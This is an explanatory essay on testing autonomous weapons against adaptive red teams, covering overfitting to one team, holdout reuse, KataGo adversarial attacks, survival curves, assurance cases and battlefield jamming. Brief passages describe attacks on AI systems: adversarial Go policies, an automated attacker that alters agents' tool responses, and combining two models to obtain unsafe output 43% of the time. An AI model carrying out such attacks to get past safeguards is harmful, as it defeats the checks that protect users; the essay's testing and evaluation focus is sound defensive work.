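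It would help if someone outside the programme had to approve any new limit on the red team and record the reason for it. The red team should also be able to send its report to people who don't depend on the weapon's success. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at Joint Forces Command and received no feedback. The Pentagon declassified part of the report in 2024, 11 years after Jones requested it.

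## Overfitting a weapon to the same red team

Even when a red team has complete freedom and honest controllers, its results can become less informative each time it tests the same weapon. The team finds a weakness, the developers fix it, and the weapon scores higher when the same team tests it again. The score rises even if the weapon has become harder for this team to beat but not for other enemies. A weapon can thus overfit to a red team, just as a machine learning program overfits when it does well on the examples its developers used to tune it and worse on new ones.

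Suppose the interceptor drone has 20 exploitable weaknesses. The red team knows how to find eight of them, and the developers fix two each round. A fresh team of equal skill could find a random eight of the original 20.

| Rounds of repair | Weaknesses left | The same team can find | A fresh team would find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 6.4 |
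| 3 | 14 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 4.8 |

After four rounds, the original team finds nothing, although 12 weaknesses remain. A fresh team would find about five of them. The chance that a fresh team would also find nothing is about 1 in 126,000, because the eight weaknesses it could find would have to be exactly the eight that the developers had fixed.

The repairs did help, since a fresh team would find 40% fewer weaknesses than at the start. But if a programme tests until its original red team finds nothing, that team's last report will be clean whether the weapon started with 8 weaknesses or 200.

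Real repairs can also be narrower than in the example. If the red team gets past the interceptor with heated decoys, the developers may add recordings of those decoys to the training data. The team brings the same decoys to the next test, the interceptor ignores them, and everyone records the weakness as fixed, even though slightly hotter decoys might still work. Nobody has cheated, and the developers may sincerely believe they have solved the general problem.

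### What statistics says about reusing a test

Machine learning developers face a similar problem with data. They usually train a program on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another, the holdout set. The measurement is fair as long as the holdout set has not influenced the program. If developers test the program on the holdout set, change it based on the result and test it there again, some of the measured improvement will come from luck with those examples.

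*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Each example in its experiment consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen at random from two, so no program could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 as a holdout set, kept the numbers that seemed related to the label in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest to predict the label. These predictions were over 63% accurate on the holdout set, because each of the 500 numbers had matched the holdout labels slightly by chance and combining them added these chance matches together.

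Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, and Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the average on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the figures are close.
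3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst cannot work out the exact holdout figure by asking many similar questions. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average until the budget runs out, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. One of their bounds works out at a holdout set of

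n = 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

examples, where m is the number of questions, B the budget, τ the allowed error and β the chance that any answer exceeds it. This is a cautious figure. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with only 10,000 holdout examples, using settings outside those the proof covers.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed population and do not change while the analyst works. A red team's sorties are not independent, and the team learns from every test. The method also depends on telling the analyst very little, whereas a red team's main use during development is to explain exactly how it won. It also requires too many sorties. For 20 questions, a budget of four, an allowed error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula calls for about 4.5 million independent sorties.

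Even if all these conditions held, the guarantee would cover only the average result against the population that supplied the examples. If that population is one team's attacks, Thresholdout would accurately estimate how the weapon performs against that team but would not reveal the 12 weaknesses that the team cannot find.

A simpler result from Dwork and colleagues is more useful to a weapons tester. If developers receive only a pass or a fail after each test, five tests can produce at most 2⁵ = 32 different sequences of results. The chance that a sixth test misleads them is then at most 32 times what it would have been without the earlier reports, so a 0.1% chance could rise to at most 3.2%. The testers must fix the test in advance, so this works for a sealed set of learned adversaries that no longer change, but not for people who keep learning. The drawback is that developers who see only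 a "fail" don't learn what to repair.

### Repairs to Go programs

The best public evidence on this cycle of attack and repair comes from Go, because researchers trained new attackers after the repairs and published the results. Wang and colleagues added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early. It completely blocked the first attacker, the only one known at the time, and hardly affected normal play. Without search, the repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one.

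The next attacker, which captured large rings of stones, won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without search. It beat the unrepaired program just as reliably, so the repair had not created the weakness. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 109 times as many as training the first. A testing programme that gave every round the same small amount of computing could easily have missed the weakness.

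KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 search steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. Using a slightly different ring attack, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move.

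Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and trained new attackers against each:

- **Training on known positions.** This was KataGo's own approach, which its developers continued and extended to new attacks as people found them.
- **Nine rounds of attack and repair.** In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker against the repaired program.
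- **A different kind of neural network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Games won by earlier attackers | Games won by a new attacker (65,536 search steps) |
|---|---|---|
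| Training on known positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few per cent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

All three programs would have looked nearly safe if they had been tested only against earlier attackers. The new attackers in the table all still captured rings, but the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. An amateur can stop any of these attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring first, so people might reasonably assume that a program trained on some ring attacks would cope with the rest.

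David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a likely explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work. Ring positions come in an enormous number of combinations, varying in features such as the size of the ring and whether the stones inside it can survive. They seldom occur when the program plays itself, so it learns few of them. Wu thinks an attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws somewhat arbitrarily and exploits those without discovering the many others. A red team rewarded for wins may behave similarly.

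The repairs did make attacks harder. The original ring attacker had won most of its games against the unrepaired program even at ten million search steps. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 search steps but very few at 4,096. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more such training could make attacks on KataGo require more resources than attackers have. Tseng and colleagues also suggest a large enough collection of attacks might produce a full defence, but finding attacks was the bottleneck, as training the attackers in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

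Repairs can also weaken a system against ordinary opponents. With 4,096 search steps each, the program that had been through nine rounds of rep
air lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers retrained a simulated robot against an attacker that had been winning 87% of the time. The attacker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the robot lost its ability to play against a normal opponent. A second robot, retrained against both the attacker and normal opponents, mostly kept that ability. New attackers then beat both retrained robots by lying on the ground and tripping them, at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original robot.

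Research since then has not overturned these results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined KataGo's type of network with transformer layers. In 24 games from the old ring attacker, what they call the attack probability fell from 70% to 24%. The change improved recognition of known attacks, but the vision transformer's results against old and new attackers show that such a figure can be a poor guide to performance against the next attack. An undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with.

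Training against more varied opponents helps only partly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several training methods in a two-player game. Methods that train against a population of opponents, including PSRO and a league, generally produced policies harder to exploit. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat the policies from every method more than half the time.

The Go results could overstate the problem for weapons, because the attackers had unlimited practice and grey-box access to the program, which few enemies would have with a new weapon. But the results could also understate it. Go has fixed rules and few legal moves, and the researchers could measure every win exactly, while a weapon's developers have to defend against many more possible actions with much less data.

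### Held-out opponents and rotating teams

A held-out opponent is a red team or learned adversary that the testers keep away from development and use only for the final measurement. In the example with 20 weaknesses, it would find about five that the regular team could not. For this to work, its members must not have helped develop the weapon or read the regular team's reports. The developers must not know its methods, and they should freeze the software before the test starts.

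If a fresh team finds no weaknesses in the interceptor, that is evidence that few remain. Such a team would miss all of them only about 10% of the time if there were four, and about 5% of the time if there were five. The same result from the regular team would not be evidence against weaknesses that it has never known how to find.

A held-out opponent can give only one clean measurement. Once the developers fix the weaknesses it found, a test by the same opponent is no longer independent of the repairs, so they need another opponent to check the new version. They also learn of the weaknesses late, when changes are expensive and managers want to field the weapon. A programme might therefore pay for a skilled team, receive a list of five serious weaknesses and have no time to fix them.

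When a new team tests the weapon each round, new problems appear earlier, but repairs are no faster. If the developers still fix two weaknesses a round, 12 remain after four rounds, as before. However, the fifth team reports about five weaknesses instead of none, so the developers know that they have to continue.

Each new team needs clearances, briefings and time to learn the range and the rules. More people also learn the weapon's weaknesses, which is a security risk. Scores become harder to compare, because a drop may mean the weapon got worse or the new team is better. Having each team test both the previous version and the current one helps to show which is the cause, but it roughly doubles the flying.

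Testers can estimate how many weaknesses a version has by having two teams attack it independently. If each team finds eight weaknesses and three are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 8 / 3, or about 21. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. But teams from the same school tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low. If six were on both lists, the estimate would be about 11 even if the true number was 20. The testers, having found 10, would wrongly believe that they had found nearly everything.

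### New adversaries after every fix

In simulation, testers can train a new adversary after each repair. Unlike a human team, the new adversary can start without any memory of earlier rounds. Continuing to train the old adversary often takes less computation but tends to produce variations on the old attack. Starting with a new adversary does not guarantee a different attack, however.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes an automated version of the cycle. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze the system and train an exploiter against it. They score earlier versions of the system against all the exploiters so far and use the scores to decide how often each exploiter should appear in training. They then train the system against that mix of exploiters, along with other opponents.

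As with a league, testers need a separate adversary for the final measurement. After their nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used an attacker that had never played against any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 search steps.

Training a new adversary can still take a lot of computation. The attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained to check their defences each took about 1,400 to 4,500 GPU-days, including the training of the attackers they started from. A new adversary also cannot replace a new human team if the simulator leaves out the relevant tactic.

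### Testing every version against every opponent

Testers who keep the old versions of the weapon and the old opponents can test every version against every opponent. The success rates below are invented. Opponent A trained against version 1 of the interceptor, B against version 2 and C against version 3.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 40% | 85% | 60% |
| Opponent B | 45% | 35% | 80% |
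| Opponent C | 50% | 45% | 40% |

A developer who tests each new version only against the previous opponent would report success rates of 85% and then 80%. But each version succeeds only 35% to 40% of the time against the opponent trained to beat it, so three versions have brought no clear progress. The table also shows that version 3 lost some of the protection against A that version 2 had gained. Opponent C does well against all three versions, which suggests that the weakness it exploits was there from the start.

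Tseng and colleagues made a table of this kind for their nine rounds. With a moderate amount of search, each repaired program typically beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and each attacker typically beat all earlier programs. Someone who looked only at the programs' results against old attackers would have seen steady success.

The number of tests grows quickly with each new version and opponent. Ten versions and ten opponents give 100 combinations, and 20 sorties for each would take 2,000 sorties, more than in all of Gauntlet 2. An eleventh version and opponent would add another 420. Most of the table therefore has to come from simulation, with live tests of a few important cells. Human teams are hard to include because nobody can restore a team to what it knew a year ago. Testers can replay its old tactics as scripts, but these would not react to what the weapon does.

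A policy can also overfit to the table itself. Bighashdel and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against the equilibrium of the current table may do poorly outside it. One remedy they describe gives every policy already in the table a minimum probability of appearing in training, even if it has zero probability in the equilibrium.

### The case for keeping one expert team

The example with 20 weaknesses is unfair to an experienced team in two ways. It assumes the team never learns to find anything new, although people who study a weapon for years should get better at finding its weaknesses. A team that learned two new methods a round would not run out of weaknesses after four rounds. The example also assumes a fresh team finds a random selection of weaknesses. Some are much easier to find than others, and the regular team will usually have found the easy ones first. A less skilled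 new team might then look for weaknesses the developers fixed long ago, miss the difficult ones that remain, and produce another clean report.

An expert team also wastes fewer sorties on learning the range, knows which results are surprising, and can tell whether a repair fixes the cause of a failure or only blocks the attack that revealed it. This matters when a programme has only a few dozen live sorties. Developers may also share details more willingly with people they know, but a team that knows the developers can be reluctant to embarrass them.

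These advantages are greatest during development, when the aim is to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible, while the expert team's blind spots matter most in the final measurement. A programme that can afford only a few extra weeks of red teaming could keep its experts throughout and use the extra weeks for a fresh team at the end. The fresh team could work alone at first, then use the experts' notes for the last few days, with separate records for the two periods. Wins from the first period would show what the experts had missed, and the notes would let the newcomers try to exploit weaknesses that take years of experience to find.

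## Reporting how strong the test opponent was

A clean report from a fresh red team is reassuring only if the team could have beaten the weapon. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) show how much a good result can depend on the opponent. They ran two automated defenders 100 times each in CAGE 4, the network simulation in which Trident attacked its defenders. The defenders scored −187 and −136 against the standard scripted attacker. Against a second attacker, they scored −1,116 and −843, losses about six times as large.

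The second attacker was not especially advanced. Rice and colleagues wrote it by hand and gave it the same actions as the standard one. It spent less time exploring, took full control of machines sooner and returned more often to do damage on machines it already controlled. A programme that had tested only against the standard attacker could have reported a pass without knowing how easily a different attacker would change the result.

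Readers often can't tell how far to trust published results. Rice and colleagues checked five tables that compare CAGE 4 scores, and none gave all the information needed to make the scores comparable, such as which attacker was used. Changing the attacker moved each defender's score by more than 700 points, while the top two entries on the contest's leaderboard are less than 5 points apart.

### What to state about the opponent

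Readers of a test report need enough detail to judge which real enemies the opponent resembled. For the interceptor drone, with invented entries, that might look like this:

| What to report | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the weapon | Public brochure and videos of two flights | A team that knows the sensor type can choose suitable decoys at once |
| Access to a copy | None | A team with a copy can practise in private |
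| Time | Four people for 100 hours, including preparation | Some weaknesses take weeks to find |
| Money | $40,000 | It limits how many drones the team can lose |
| Number of attempts | 20 sorties | An unlikely attack may work eventually |
| Equipment | Commercial drones and decoys, no jammer | The result provides no evidence about jamming |
| Learning between attempts | Team saw each result and could change tactics overnight | Without this, the opponent was not adaptive |

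The number of attempts is easy to overlook. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an enemy who attacks 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Researchers who attack AI models already publish descriptions of this kind, which they call threat models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker of AI agents. The attacker can alter one tool response or a few unprotected files, and can query the target only a limited number of times. It sometimes sees everything the target did after an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) follows the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the system's design, so the result reflects the strength of the defence more than the ignorance of the attacker. A weapons programme could use one team with this knowledge and one without, since an enemy may start with little information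 and later capture a weapon.

A team with plenty of time and money may still lack skill, so testers should also report how it did on a task of known difficulty. For example, they could report how many planted faults the team found, or how often it beat an older version of the weapon.

### Why 60 engagements without a failure prove little

Suppose the interceptor stops the attacker in all 60 engagements of a test. If its true failure rate is p and the engagements are independent random draws, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of engagements gives approximately this upper limit.

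This statement is correct for engagements drawn at random as they were in the test, but an enemy chooses its tactics. Suppose the interceptor always misses a drone that stops and hovers just before the two meet, and that drones do this in 1% of the random engagements. The test would still have a 55% chance of recording no failures (0.99⁶⁰). An enemy who discovered the weakness would hover every time, and the failure rate would rise from 1% to 100%.

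Adding more random engagements doesn't solve the problem. After 3,000 engagements with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. But a test of that size has a 55% chance of missing a weakness that appears in one random engagement in 5,000, and an enemy could use that weakness in every attack.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) proposes that people who red-team AI models first state the probabilities of different threats and use them to define the quantity they want to estimate. A weapons tester who did this would make clear which mix of attacks the 5% refers to, though the enemy could still change the mix.

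If red teams choose the 60 attacks themselves, the test is more realistic, but the attacks are no longer random or independent. When three teams fly 20 sorties each, the 60 sorties may provide only as much information as about nine independent ones, as in the earlier example. The upper limit then rises from 5% to about 28%, and it applies only to the average against teams like those three.

### Measuring the effort to defeat a weapon

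Testers can instead measure how much work it takes to beat the weapon. Suppose five red teams each get 100 hours to find a way past the interceptor. A defeat counts only if the team can repeat it in most of its next ten sorties, which excludes lucky hits. Three teams succeed, after 12, 30 and 55 hours, and the other two fail.

A graph of this result has hours along the bottom and the share of teams that have not yet succeeded up the side. The line starts at 100% and steps down to 80% at hour 12, 60% at hour 30 and 40% at hour 55. It then stays level until hour 100, where the data end. Medical researchers use the same graph, called a survival curve, to show how long patients live after a treatment. The median here is 55 hours, when the line first falls to 50% or below.

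An average would be misleading because two times are unknown. The three successful teams took 32 hours on average, but this leaves out the two teams that the weapon held off longest. Counting those two at 100 hours each raises the average to 59, which is still too low because both would have needed more time.

A survival curve counts each team for as long as it took part, even if it never succeeded. If one of the unsuccessful teams had left after 40 hours, for example, it would count until then, and two teams would remain at hour 55. When one of those two succeeded, the curve would drop from 60% to 30% instead of to 40%.

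Measuring the effort needed to defeat a system can reveal progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. For example, the Go program KataGo was defeated again after researchers blocked the first attack, but the next successful attacker took about 109 times as much computation to train.

Five teams are too few for precise figures. Even if they are a random sample of similar teams, the share that would still be unsuccessful after 100 hours could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The curve also provides no evidence about longer efforts, and an enemy state can work for far more than 100 hours. The teams worked 297 hours in total and defeated the interceptor three times, or once per 99 hours. If that rate stayed constant, fewer than 1% of teams would still be unsuccessful after 500 hours. But the rate might fall once teams had tried the obvious ideas, or rise as they learned more about the interceptor.

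### The second defeat is much cheaper

The hours in the example are the time teams took to discover a way past the interceptor. Once one team has found a way, it can tell the others, and the same method will probably work on every interceptor with the same software until the developers fix the weakness. The fastest team took 12 hours. If repeating its method takes half an hour of preparation, 100 defeats would take 61.5 hours in total, or about 37 minutes each.

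The median of 55 hours can understate the risk, because an enemy with several teams needs only one to succeed. One of the five test teams had succeeded by hour 12. If each enemy team has the same 20% chance of succeeding within 12 hours, and ten teams work independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds in that time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A more skilled team than any in the test might need even less time.

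Testers should report the effort needed to find a way to defeat the weapon separately from the effort needed to repeat it. They can measure the second by giving a successful team's notes to a team that failed and timing how long the second team takes to win. A method that needs an exceptional pilot will spread slowly, whereas one that can be explained in a text message could reach a whole army in a day. Testers must keep the teams apart until this part of the test, or later teams will appear to find the weakness faster than they could have on their own.

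### Assurance cases

An assurance case is one way to turn these measurements into a reason to trust the weapon. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims.

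Here are two possible cases for the interceptor:

| | Broad case | Narrow case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The interceptor works against adaptive adversaries | Most teams with commercial drones and no access to the software need over ten hours to defeat it |
| Evidence | No failures in 60 random engagements | None of five such teams succeeded within ten hours |
| Argument | Random engagements resemble those an enemy would choose | The five teams resemble other teams with the same resources |

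The broad argument is false, because an enemy looks for the engagements that a random draw would rarely include. The narrow one is at least plausible. If the five teams are a random sample of similar teams, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 45% of such teams would succeed within ten hours. The formula is the same as for the 60 engagements, but the testers are sampling teams, and each team is free to look for the worst attack. The testers must choose the ten-hour limit before the test, because a limit picked after seeing that the fastest team took 12 hours would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

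Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, tools and sources of information. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight underlying assumptions, including that repeated trials are comparable and that a component behaves the same way inside a larger system. Agentic AI weakens all eight, so the documented methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Once they mature, the methods could support narrower claims, such as that the system is reliable in one defined role or that a separate check blocks certain actions.

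In one experiment, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two AI models, although each model had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The tests of the separate models were accurate, but they did not justify a claim about the combination.

The study concerns systems that help commanders plan and make decisions, so it applies to weapons only by analogy. Its conclusions are based on how such systems work and on published practice, mainly American, British and NATO, and it includes no operational tests. Richard and colleagues also warn that defining a system's operating conditions is harder in war than on roads, because the battlefield is contested. This is a reason for claims about a weapon to include the opponent's resources.

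Narrow claims may leave out what a commander most needs to know. The claim about the interceptor, for example, provides no assurance against an enemy who has stolen the software. Richard and colleagues suggest making a named authority responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which the evidence expires.

### Who can check the claims

In the United States, much of the public evidence about weapons came from the annual reports of the Pentagon's operational test office. On 30 July 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* relays a Bloomberg report that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now officially need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

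The Pentagon's stated reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports. The concern is reasonable in principle, since AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for related weaknesses. But foreign governments had years to copy the reports, and on 17 August many were still online for anyone who knew the addresses. POGO has also posted copies. Removing the links therefore probably inconveniences the public more than a foreign intelligence service. The argument is stronger for future reports, and an official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether those will be public.

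The legal dispute involves two sections of federal law. One, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, requires the director to report to Congress every year and, if the report is classified or controlled, to include a version that needs no safeguarding or limits on distribution. Congress extended this rule to controlled reports in 2022, after the office had moved many performance details into a restricted version. In a letter of 12 August published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have an unclassified report, and ask the Pentagon to restore the missing reports. The section mentions only a version for Congress.

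Under another section of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must post legally required reports to Congress on a public website "to the maximum extent practicable". POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law. However, the section exempts reports with information that the Secretary determines should stay private for national security reasons. The dispute seems to depend on whether the Secretary made that determination, and whether it can apply to a report written so that it would need no safeguarding. The duty to post also applies only to reports submitted to Congress after 26 December 2013.

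Critics see the removal as part of a wider loss of oversight. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, shows that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had 126 authorised civilian positions before cuts in mid-2025, 30 after them and 45 by January 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which the office needs to judge whether a test's jamming was realistic. In July, the Pentagon blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in two decades, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026).

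The old reports were an imperfect check. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that they had already lost most of their critical content. Checks inside the department are also limited. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the department's responsible-AI office had filled only three of ten positions in February 2026.

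### Publishing results without helping the enemy

Publishing a weakness saves the enemy the work of finding it. In the interceptor example, a public description of the fastest team's method would cut the effort to defeat the weapon from 12 hours to half an hour. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the red team was any good, and makes it easier for a programme to leave a known weakness unrepaired.

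Testers can reduce this conflict by publishing the opponent's resources and the survival curve while keeping the method secret. Congress can learn a good deal about the weapon from a statement such as "Five teams without access to the software had 100 hours each, and three succeeded", which gives an enemy little help in beating it. The statement still reveals that a weakness exists and is worth looking for, so a programme might delay publishing it until the developers have fixed the weakness and a new team has tested the fix. Meanwhile, reviewers who have security clearances and do not answer to the programme could read the full record and report publicly whether the evidence supports the claim.

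## Testing after fielding as the enemy adapts

In early 2014, the US Army test-fired a new version of Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Half of the shells landed within 2 metres of their aim point. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the shell met its 10-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming. But most of the Excalibur shells fired in Ukraine in 2023 missed.

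The test result may well have been correct, but it described the shell's accuracy against the jamming the testers used, and the summary omits how strong that jamming was and whether its operators could adjust it. Once a weapon is fielded, an enemy can record its signals, examine the wreckage and try one countermeasure after another. An earlier test result can therefore lose value even if nobody changes the weapon.

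Excalibur flies to coordinates its crew programs into it, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is still a useful case because few weapons have public figures from both a test and a war. But the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable, because the published accounts do not establish that Ukraine fired the version tested in 2014.

### Satellite-guided weapons under jamming

In 2024, The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of Western weapons. According to the assessments, more than 50% of Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but Russian jamming reduced the rate to below 10% over the next several months. Ukraine then stopped using the shell.

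Other sources give slightly different figures. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave Congress the same two percentages and said the fall took six weeks, according to the Isegoria blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The low figures are the least certain because Ukraine fired far fewer shells later in the period and observers did not see where many of them landed.

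An adversary can adapt again after a weapon is repaired, as Russia did with the JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs dropped from aircraft. The JDAM surprised the Russians in February 2023, but its success rate dropped within weeks, and some bombs missed by more than a kilometre. The manufacturers delivered a more jam-resistant version in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The repair was still worthwhile, since the hit rate was above 60% for much of the year.

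Some weapons remained more effective. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small bombs hit their targets, although Ukraine had received them only in November 2023 and the assessments ended the following April. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become much less effective within a year.

Ukraine has also responded to jamming by giving drones more autonomy, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes. A drone that steers itself over the last few hundred metres needs no radio link for that part of the flight. This gives the enemy less reason to jam the link and more reason to deceive the camera, so earlier tests against jamming would become less relevant.

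### How long a countermeasure takes

Six weeks is the most widely quoted figure for the time between a new technology's appearance and the enemy's countermeasure in Ukraine's drone war. *La guerre des drones* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report for the French Senate, gives this as an average. The figure also appears in a hearing record from the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, and in The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026), which attributes it to a French parliamentary committee. These are probably not three independent estimates, and the Senate report's summary does not explain how the average was measured.

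CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes an analyst who estimated that the adaptation cycle takes two weeks to three months. Large changes take longer. Kostiuk and colleagues count eight phases in the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025, or about one every six months. In 2023, for instance, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to jamming, spread in 2024.

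Defenders also need time to recover. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia countered Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones with faster, jet-powered attack drones. In early summer 2026, Ukraine stopped only 50% to 60% of them. By December, the Ukrainian General Staff was reporting 77.4%, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). Even with constant wartime practice, Ukraine took months to regain much of what it had lost.

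### The official advice

The Department of Defense's guidebook has an entry on post-acceptance testing, which happens after the military has accepted a weapon for fielding. It recommends continuous monitoring through data logs and user feedback, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to defeat the fielded system. It also notes that this testing requires staff and equipment, can disrupt operations, and risks exposing sensitive data.

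The guidebook justifies these tests mainly by the complexity of autonomous systems and the rarity of their worst failures. Both would be good reasons even without an enemy. An enemy who learns also limits the time for finding and fixing problems, but the entry doesn't specify how often to test or how large a drop in performance should trigger a repair.

The Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, found in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) that the threats used to set a programme's requirements often differ from those in its operational test years later. It recommended that programme offices fund teams to assess new threats continuously. It also recommended that weapons report data on their own performance and that the Department of Defense collect data from training and operations in a repository.

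The board also separates the parts of a threat that change slowly from those that change quickly. Physics limits a missile's speed, so planners can set requirements around it years ahead. The way a sensor operates or a system makes decisions can change much faster. A programme could therefore keep the same test data on fast targets for a year but repeat its tests against decoys every month.

### From mission data to a new release

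Continuous evaluation starts with a record of every mission. For the interceptor drone, this would include the software version, the weather, what the sensors detected, which behaviour the drone used, what the attacker did and whether it got through. The base should also record attackers that the interceptor failed to detect, or the log will overstate the drone's performance. Le Gleut and colleagues recommend that France systematically collect and share sensor data from missions, with special arrangements for protected data.

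Engineers next have to detect a change in the success rate and find its cause. They can compare results across software versions, regions and types of attack, and examine wreckage. The French hearing record describes Russian Shahed attack drones that carried rear-facing cameras in response to interceptors. Engineers would see only more misses in the success rates, but they could find the camera by examining a wreck and then test whether approaching from another angle helps.

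Some fixes are software changes, but others require new equipment or tactics. Ukrainian forces once detected Russian drones by sound and shot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew the drones 400 metres higher, out of range, a former Latvian security adviser told The Canadian Press. Better detection software would not have let the guns reach them.

Testers then try the repaired weapon against the new tactic and variations of it that the enemy has not used yet. They also repeat the tests against old tactics, in case the repair has reopened an earlier weakness. A held-out opponent should also test the weapon. If it passes, the developers release the new version, first to a few units and then to the rest, and start a new record for it.

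### Detecting a drop in success

Suppose the interceptor has been stopping 80% of attackers, and its developers want to know quickly if the rate falls to 50%. They could use the cumulative sum test, which factories use to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. It updates a running total after every mission. If the developers instead calculated the success rate once a month, good results from early in the month would partly hide a fall in the middle of it.

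The total starts at zero. Each result changes it by the logarithm of how much more likely that result would be at the lower success rate:

- A failure is 2.5 times as likely at 50% success as at 80% (0.5 / 0.2), so it adds ln 2.5 = 0.92.
- A success is 0.625 times as likely (0.5 / 0.8), so it changes the total by ln 0.625 = −0.47.

If the total would fall below zero, the analyst resets it to zero, so that a long run of successes cannot hide a later decline. In symbols, the total after mission n is

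S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + w_n),

where w_n is 0.92 for a failure and −0.47 for a success. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches 4. Here is an invented example:

| Mission | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 0.92 |
| 2 | Success | 0.45 |
| 3 | Failure | 1.37 |
| 4 | Failure | 2.29 |
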